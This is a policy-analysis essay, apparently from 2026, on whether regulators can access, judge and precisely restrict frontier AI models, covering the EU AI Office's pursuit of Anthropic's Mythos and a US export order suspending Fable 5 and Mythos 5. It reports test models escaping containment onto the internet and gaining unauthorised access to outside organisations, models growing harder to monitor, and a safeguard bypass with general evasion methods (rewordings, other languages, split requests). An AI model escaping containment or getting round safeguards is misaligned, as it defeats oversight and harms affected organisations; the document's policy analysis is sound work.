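In 2026 the EU spent about five months trying to get access to one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced it in April and described it as better than humans at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities. The company gave a preview to a small group of mainly US organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so they could fix their software before any wider release, as Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. No EU institution was in the group. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

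On 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos. Anthropic had declined to meet the parliamentarians, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (both reported in LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Sioli said her office's analysis had found "significant capabilities" in Mythos. Without access, the Office must have relied on documents and other people's tests.

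Days later, OpenAI offered the Commission its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. The Decoder reported that when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question. Also in May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to be given access to Mythos. According to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), Commission officials were due in San Francisco by the end of the month to ask for access.

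Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model in early June. A source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the two sides still had to agree on how to secure that access. On 10 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it. This was Mythos 5, not Claude Mythos Preview, the version at issue in May.

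For most of this time the Commission had no legal power to demand anything. Providers' duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or sanction them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Virkkunen said in June that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Events in spring 2026 therefore provide little evidence of whether an authority with a legal right to examine a model can do so in practice.

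The US government was also an obstacle. Schaefer reported that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. The US order of June against access by foreign nationals may have slowed the handover further. A European fine would not have removed the US restrictions. If one government demands access and another bans it, a company will probably obey the one that can hurt it more.

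Even after 2 August, the Commission might have had trouble using Article 92 to demand access to Mythos. Anthropic had never released it generally, and a preview for selected, mostly American organisations does not obviously count as placing it on the EU market. Sioli also looked ahead to a general release when speaking to Parliament.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The contrast with Mythos mainly shows that some companies give access faster than others. It does not establish that the Act's new powers made the difference, because OpenAI was already offering models to the Commission in May, when nobody could compel it to, and it wanted to sell GPT-6 Astra widely. The Next Web describes the Mythos arrangement as voluntary, and the Commission has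 not said whether political pressure or the new powers led to it. It is still unknown whether the Commission could get access if a company flatly refused.

ENISA is also the wrong body to carry out an evaluation under Article 92, which is a job for the AI Office or for experts whom the Commission appoints. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, and according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), it is testing how well Mythos 5 detects vulnerabilities, which is useful for defending European networks. Its findings could prompt an Article 92 evaluation, but The Next Web says it's unclear what would happen if the tests turned up a serious problem.

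### Which version, and where to keep it

Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, and the configuration greatly affects what the tests can show. If ENISA has query access with every safeguard in place and the model refuses to attack a test network, ENISA learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about what the model could do for someone who stole it. Testing with the safeguards off would show what the model could do for a thief, but almost nothing about the safeguards. Anthropic has also released a restricted Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards, and Nieuws.nl reported in September that ENISA did not yet have access to it. Results for one version might not hold for the other.

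It is also unclear whether the EU had a secure place to keep the model. When journalists asked Regnier in May what safeguards the Commission was preparing in case it got access, he said only that it would take the necessary precautions. In June, the source close to the talks still described a framework for secure access as something to be put in place. The implementing regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols but doesn't designate a facility where the Commission would hold a provider's weights.

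The security risk might matter less than it seems. With query access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and the agency mostly has to protect its accounts and its findings. The findings are still sensitive, because a list of unrepaired flaws in European software would be valuable to an attacker. For deeper grades of access, officials could examine the weights where they are already stored, as Casper and colleagues proposed. That avoids a second copy, but the evaluators would be working on the provider's machines and partly trusting what those machines show them.

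Access also seems to depend on reputation. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers and a low risk of leaks. Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and contrasted it with the British institute's record. If Law is right, an authority that can protect a model and test it well might get voluntary access sooner than one with a better statute.

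Some officials thought the affair was overblown. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament's hearing that companies were already successfully repairing their software with less sophisticated AI models. Despina Spanou of the Commission said that several coming models would raise the same issues, and that Europe should get on with basic security in the meantime. This argument seems sound for defending networks, but it doesn't help an authority decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to sell.

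### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests under the new powers on 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complex than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks.

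According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on reporting by Euractiv, the Commission's questions to leading developers included how they protect their models and buildings, and how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. Nemko describes the requests to more than 30 companies as a separate set about copyright, but MLex, citing a Commission spokesman, reported that those requests also covered safety and security.

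All of this is access to documents, the lowest grade of access. That is a reasonable start with so many companies, and misleading answers can lead to a fine. But the Commission can only catch a misleading answer if it has something to compare it with. An answer about outside evaluators is fairly easy to check because the Office can ask the evaluators, but to check a claim that nobody could steal the weights, the Office would need people to try to steal them.

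### The autumn inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had a more specific reason to ask about containment. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 9 September, the day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which four of its models, including Mythos 5, had reached the open internet during tests.

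Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. On 9 October, the Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping control and on whether humans will still be able to monitor them, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Virkkunen told the panel that the Office's first requests dealt partly with whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

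Uuk reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Full access to the weights would not let an examiner count past incidents. The answers are in logs and in what staff remember, and for now the Commission is getting them through the companies' written accounts.

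By early December this was not yet an investigation in legal terms, although news reports had called it one since October. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The implementing regulation lets the Commission request information, evaluate models and ask for measures before it opens proceedings. In an open letter, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market. They complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves.

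### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

Lawyers who dispute the Commission's authority point out that both companies' incidents happened during tests, and rely on the Act's exclusion of research models that are not yet on the market. Articles 91 and 92 both apply to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". If an escaped test model does not count as a general-purpose AI model, the Commission may lack the right to examine it, in addition to lacking the right to restrict it.

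The Commission's side has several replies. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that in October Virkkunen called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the planned proceedings argued more specifically that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act also applies to some extent before a model is released, since a provider has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will rank among the most advanced, according to the Commission's page about the August powers.

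The lawyers' objection seems stronger against an evaluation of a model than against a request for information. OpenAI sells other models in Europe, so it is a provider whatever the status of the ones that escaped. Article 91 covers any information needed to assess "compliance of the provider", and how a company contains its test models is decent evidence of how it assesses risk generally. A company could much more easily resist an Article 92 demand for access to an unreleased model. The dispute may also be narrower for Mythos 5. By September it had gone to a limited number of approved users, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic would struggle to describe it as purely a research model from then on, whatever it was during the tests.

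If the Commission fines either company, the Court of Justice will probably have to decide. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and a court case would add to that. Until the Court rules, a developer has a respectable legal argument for refusing the AI Office access to an unreleased model, and can keep testing the model.

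## Expertise: whether the authority can judge what it sees

An authority with access to a model still has to work out what the results mean. Before giving an order, it should know whether the reported danger is real, whether other available models pose the same danger, and whether the company's proposed fix works.

### What the authority has to judge

Test reports can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. A model that seems to have broken into a test network may have found the password in its instructions. Another may have failed only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Someone has to repeat the test to find out. Repeating a hacking test takes security engineers who can follow the model's actions step by step, software that lets the model act as an agent, and an isolated network for it to attack. Repeating a biology test takes specialists who can spot the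 mistake that makes a plausible answer useless, and sometimes a laboratory.

Skill matters most when many reports are false alarms. Suppose that one reported danger in ten is real, and that an office classifies 80% of both real and false reports correctly. Out of 100 reports, it will on average confirm 8 real dangers and 18 false alarms. If it issues an order for each danger it confirms, fewer than a third of its orders will be justified. If it classifies 95% of reports correctly, about two thirds will be justified.

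An order against one model also achieves little if people can do the same harm with another. In July 2026, developers on a blind coding leaderboard ranked Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Coding rankings are weak evidence of hacking ability, so an authority worried about how well one of the American models could hack would have needed to give all three the same tests, with the same tools and time limits.

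That kind of comparison requires statisticians, a large stock of unpublished tasks and enough computing power to run several models. If a new model solves 60% of hacking tasks and an older one solves 45%, the tester needs about 170 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 tasks each, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

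Judging whether a fix works takes people who are skilled at getting around safeguards. The simplest fix blocks only the prompts in the original report, so it passes any test that repeats them. Testers have to try rewordings, other languages and requests split into harmless-looking parts. They need access to the model from before and after the fix. They also need a set of ordinary requests, because a filter that blocked everything would pass the security test. Even a filter that stops 99% of attempts can fail against a persistent attacker. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 200 variations has an 87% chance of getting through at least once.

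### How many people the AI Office has

Published counts of the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140:

- In autumn 2025, the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.
- That November, it planned to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for trying out new AI systems, as reported by Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.
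- In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reported.
- On 28 July 2026, The Next Web put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people.
- At the start of enforcement in August, two units had 71 people between them, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.
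- In late September, the New York Times gave a figure of about 40 for the safety unit, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

Most of these figures are compatible because they count different things. The totals above 100 cover the whole Office. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good". The figure of 71 covers the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, so if the safety unit has 36 people, the compliance unit has 35.

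The difference between 36 and "over 40" is harder to explain. One count may include vacancies or people on loan from elsewhere, or a few people may have left over the summer. For most purposes, "about 40" is close enough.

On 31 July, the Associated Press reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office, who would begin monitoring AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). These are probably the 40 or so posts that Politis expected in 2027. If so, the Office started enforcing the rules without them.

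The Office grew by roughly 15 people between autumn 2025 and June 2026, although it had hoped to add 35 by December 2025. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 staff. Pour Demain, a non-profit, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, a little over half of Voss's figure and about 70% of Pour Demain's.

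Neither target is obviously right, but the current number looks small for the job. The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. If the safety unit divided its staff equally among them, each risk would get about ten people, including managers. Ten good people could examine one model thoroughly, but not every major release from every leading developer.

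The mix of skills matters too. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise suits the incidents of summer 2026, but it would help less in judging a claim that a model can design a pathogen.

### Why the Office struggles to hire

When Transformer investigated in autumn 2025, it blamed low pay, slow procedures and nationality requirements. Job adverts at the time offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said rigid pay scales left little room to offer more.

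Staff must also be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Baneth thought this balance was an unwritten political wish rather than a rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that Europe had few suitable experts, and that many moved to the United States for higher pay or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The search for a lead scientific adviser took much longer. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. By the time enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. Mätzler describes the adviser's job as supporting model testing and evaluation, and the Office would have wanted that support well before it could demand access to models.

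Still, the Office attracted some strong researchers. Jan Brauner came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Some experts will clearly take a large pay cut to do this work. The Commission will never match OpenAI's salaries, but it could cut the paperwork that makes it lose willing candidates.

### The British institute and its lack of legal power

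The UK's AI Security Institute has technical ability but lacks legal authority over AI systems. In August 2025, it said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. Its senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute that year.

Transformer gives several reasons for the difference. The institute started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million. The institute could pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Its staff could also concentrate on studying models, while the AI Office had well over 100 responsibilities under the Act.

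However, no UK law gives the institute power over developers. It tested Claude Mythos while the Commission was still negotiating for access, but such tests depend on the developer's goodwill. If the institute found something alarming and the developer disagreed, the institute could warn ministers or the public, but it couldn't order anyone to stop. Ministers would need their own legal power to do that, and in September 2026 the UK government rejected a new one for emergencies.

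The institute could share its findings with authorities that can act on them. Christoph notes that the EU, the UK and the US already belong to an international network that is developing common approaches to evaluation. However, confidentiality agreements with developers could restrict this sharing. If the Commission based an order on the findings, it would also have to defend them in court, which would be awkward if its own staff had never run the tests.

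### The American agencies

In the United States, some of the best-placed advisers on an order work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models, largely under voluntary agreements with developers. Its funding has been small by British standards. In 2024, Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million. CAISI advises but doesn't issue orders. The Commerce Department can issue them, and did so against Anthropic in June 2026 on disputed evidence.

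Lieu and Moran want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order shutdowns. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is far larger than any of the AI bodies, though it shrank from roughly 3,400 staff to roughly 2,400 during 2025. CISA mostly protects government networks and helps companies protect theirs, so its staff could probably tell whether an AI agent was really attacking a hospital and how the hospital should respond. Working out whether the model would attack again after a fix is closer to CAISI's work, so an order from Homeland Security might depend on experts in another department.

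### Whether outsiders can supply the expertise

An authority without in-house experts still has legal power, because companies must obey its orders even if it doesn't understand the technology. The more likely problems are that it stops the wrong thing or never dares to act. It might avoid both by borrowing expertise, which the EU can do in three ways: through an independent panel, contracted evaluators and the companies' own tests.

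The EU's Scientific Panel has 60 members, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. It helps with the nationality problem because up to a fifth of its members can come from outside the European Economic Area. Eleven currently do, judging by the European Commission's list, including American, British and Chinese researchers whom the AI Office couldn't normally hire. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which allows the Commission to use its powers over that model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Panel members can also carry out evaluations themselves.

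The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) makes the panel less independent of the Office than it looks. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes when all the seats are filled. If a member working on a task wants information from a company, a third of the panel must support the request, and the Office can still refuse it. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the Office has requested, so a member who investigates a model on their own initiative is apparently unpaid. The Commission may appoint a lead author and two contributors for each task, so a panel opinion could be mostly the work of three people who have other jobs.

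Speed is another concern. The Commission appointed the panel's members a year after the call for applications opened in June 2025. The panel held its special meeting on escaped models on 9 October 2026, about 11 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. When the panel first met in person, on 23 November, members were still discussing the scope of their initial work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. But the panel had already contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It may get faster, because its rules must include a "silence procedure", under which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline.

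Members can't work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. They must publicly declare other interests, including any relevant interests of close relatives. These rules still leave hard cases, such as a former employee of a developer who may have friends there, or a researcher whose employer may earn money by testing that developer's models. Excluding all such people would make the panel more independent but less knowledgeable.

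The same trade-off is sharper for contracted evaluators, because testing models is their business. They can provide whole teams and working equipment, which a panel of individuals can't. But the developers they might have to criticise are often their best customers and control their access to new models. Independent evaluators are also scarce, and Christoph describes the pool as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

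The Office is working on a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office wants evaluators to be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The system concerns outside evaluation of the most capable models in general, but the Commission would presumably hire contractors from many of the same organisations. If it required very strict financial independence, it might find nobody qualified to hire.

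Contracting can also be slow unless the authority has signed an agreement in advance. And someone at the authority has to specify the tests and recognise a poor report. A small expert staff can manage much larger outside teams, but a staff of lawyers alone would have trouble telling whether a well-presented evaluation was careful.

Relying on company tests is the fastest option. Developers have the model, the computing power and often the best engineers, and they usually run tests before release anyway. But they also have a conflict of interest, since they lose money if the results look bad. Uuk reports that the open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 asked for the capacity to check what companies declare, including their evaluation results and computing power use.

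The authority can check a company's test results without repeating every test. Suppose a company reports 100 results, 10 of them false. If the authority repeats 20 tests chosen at random and can reliably spot a false result, it has about a 90% chance of catching at least one. Together with fines for misleading answers, these checks could keep most companies honest at a modest cost. They wouldn't reveal tests that a company chose not to run. To notice those gaps, the authority needs people who know what a thorough set of tests looks like. McNeil reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, and its interviewers would need the same knowledge.

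The value of outside help depends heavily on the deadline. In three months, the Commission could hire evaluators, consult the panel and repeat a sample of the company's tests, but if it had to decide within a day, it would probably have only the company's account and whichever of its roughly 40 safety staff understood the problem.

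## Precision: whether an order can stop one thing without stopping everything

An authority that judges an AI system dangerous usually wants to stop only some of its functions or users. It can do this only if the order is precise, meaning that the available controls can separate what the order forbids from what it allows. A provider can obey an order to stop serving one customer without affecting the others, because each customer has a separate account. But no provider knows which hand its users write with, so an order to stop serving left-handed customers would force it to let some forbidden use continue or stop some use that the order allows.

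An order can also be a poor match for the danger. If the worry is that criminals will use a model to write malware, a ban on users in one country doesn't stop criminals elsewhere, even if the provider carries it out perfectly. In June 2026, a US order against two of Anthropic's models had both problems.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at hacking. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

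At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Bloomberg (2026) quoted its main sentence, which required a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement took effect immediately and applied until further notice. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

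Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use one under section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specific exports. It can do so when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get or use the item. Lutnick also relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

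The law probably does not cover people who only use a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that had used Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

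Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible and distinguished three things that export controls might cover. Controls on the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Controls on dangerous outputs would affect particular answers. Controls on any access to the running model would affect every foreign user, and Commerce imposed this kind.

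### Why everyone lost access

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status and current location as well as their citizenship. US export rules don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so Anthropic would have had to tell an Indian citizen with a green card from one with a temporary work visa. Read literally, the words "any destination worldwide" also cover an American who opens the chatbot on holiday in Spain.

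For many requests, the provider doesn't know who the user is. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that companies build models into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. A request from a bank's software arrives under the bank's account, and the bank may not record which employee caused it. Some software also switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it.

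Even an excellent nationality check would have left Anthropic in breach of the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 million users and 70 million are foreign nationals. A check that catches 99% of the foreign nationals leaves 700,000 with access. To get that number below one, the check would have to miss fewer than one in 70 million. Anthropic could therefore comply with an absolute ban only by shutting the model off for everyone, including the 30 million permitted users, about 43 for every foreign national the check would have missed. If the order had instead required reasonable measures, or a 99% success rate, those 30 million could have kept access.

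Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that shutting the models down completely may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown made the order's disruption obvious to every customer. Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few American organisations that vouched for their staff, but arranging that in one evening, under threat of criminal penalties, would have been very risky.

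### Two accounts of the danger

The government's public account came mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety.

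The two sides also disagreed about how much warning Anthropic received. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

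On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws. In a fuller account on 30 June, the company added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. When it tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

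If those tests are right, the order removed very little danger, because anyone could have got the same results from models it didn't cover, including one beyond US reach. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. But the tests covered only the examples in Amazon's report, so they don't show what someone might have achieved by using the same bypass on a harder target. Anthropic said the bypass exposed none of the abilities unique to the Mythos class.

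Part of the disagreement was about what a small bypass proves. Anthropic had set its filters to block many probably harmless requests, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It said the reported bypass had reached only this safety margin. A cautious official could reply that someone had got past the safeguards within days of the release, and that Anthropic expected people to find much broader bypasses eventually. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so blocking releases over such weaknesses would stop nearly all new ones.

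It is also unclear who in the government had judged the danger. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and had not gone through an interagency review. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is somewhat at odds with a ban, although even strong safeguards may not be enough for a model this capable.

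A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before release and had approved its deployment. If so, the government changed its mind within three days. That could be a sensible reaction to new evidence, but outsiders can't tell without seeing it. On 18 June, four members of Congress sent Lutnick a letter headed *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations and asked whether other models had the same abilities and what would persuade the department to lift the controls.

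### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations on an attached list. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* puts the number of organisations at roughly 100, all vetted US institutions.

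The change made the order much easier to carry out. Anthropic could not identify every foreign person, but it could easily compare an account with a list of 100 organisations, and it needed no new technology to do so. But the government now had to trust the listed organisations to control what their own staff did.

On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Users therefore lost one kind of help from Fable 5 rather than access to the whole model.

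Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models, technical staff to work alongside its evaluators, and quick reports of serious bypasses. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Maldonado complains that the settlement produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government, so other developers can't tell how to avoid a similar order.

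### What the letter achieved

The case is good evidence for compelled ability. Within hours, and without touching a server, the government took a leading model away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people. S&P Global reported that Kessler told the committee other AI companies had now learned that BIS could restrict the spread of their models too. The conditions were favourable, because a US company with a great deal to lose hosted the models and could cut off access itself. Anthropic was also willing to obey before any court had ruled on the legal question.

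But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it could not carry out the order as written, and Americans lost access along with foreigners. The government might not have minded, because it had already asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model. The order had this effect even though export law, which gave the government power over transfers to foreigners, gave it no obvious power to take a product away from Americans.

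A perfect nationality check would have let Americans keep using Fable 5, including any American criminal who knew the bypass. This would have made the order more precise but less effective against hacking.

| What the order could have required | What Anthropic would have had to check | Who would have lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights from foreign persons | The status of its own staff | Some employees |
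| Keep foreign persons from using the models | The status and location of every user | In practice, everyone |
| Serve only listed organisations | Each customer's account | Everyone not on the list |
| Block one hacking behaviour | The content of each request | Nobody completely, though some harmless requests would fail |

Blocking the behaviour matches the reported danger best, but Anthropic took more than two weeks to develop and test the new classifier with the government and could not have done so in 90 minutes. A government that sincerely believed an attack was imminent would have had a decent case for stopping everything first and narrowing the order later. Its case would be weaker if it could have disclosed the problem privately and given Anthropic time to fix it, as Maldonado recommends.

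### When people depend on the system

Even if a provider can stop a system cleanly, the authority may hesitate because too many people need it. After the June order, the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. TechSpot reported Legion's claim that each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive. Few organisations can have come to rely heavily on Fable 5, which had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's older models were still running. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would have been much more disruptive.

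Users' dependence on an AI system can keep an authority from ordering it stopped. Suppose that stopping the system costs its users $50 million a day and that finding and fixing a suspected fault takes ten days, for a total of $500 million. If the authority sees a 5% chance that the fault will cause $6 billion of damage in those ten days, the expected damage is $300 million. An authority that compares only the cost of the stop with the expected damage will leave the system running. If users have a backup that can handle 80% of the work, the stop costs only $100 million and becomes worthwhile.

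The developer can do this calculation too. If it knows that stopping the system would cause more harm than the authority can accept, it has less reason to take the threat seriously. The authority may also face pressure to end a stop early. Rozenshtein thought the US government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could reduce confidence in the whole American AI industry. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration wanted the fault fixed and Fable 5 back on general release "as soon as possible".

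Foreign customers of American AI depend on the US government's decisions, and each time it uses its power to stop a model, they have more reason to move to models it cannot stop. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI had become infrastructure as essential as electricity, and that people who control infrastructure can unplug it. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers or hesitate to put the best American models into critical operations.

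### The Defense Department's exit from Claude

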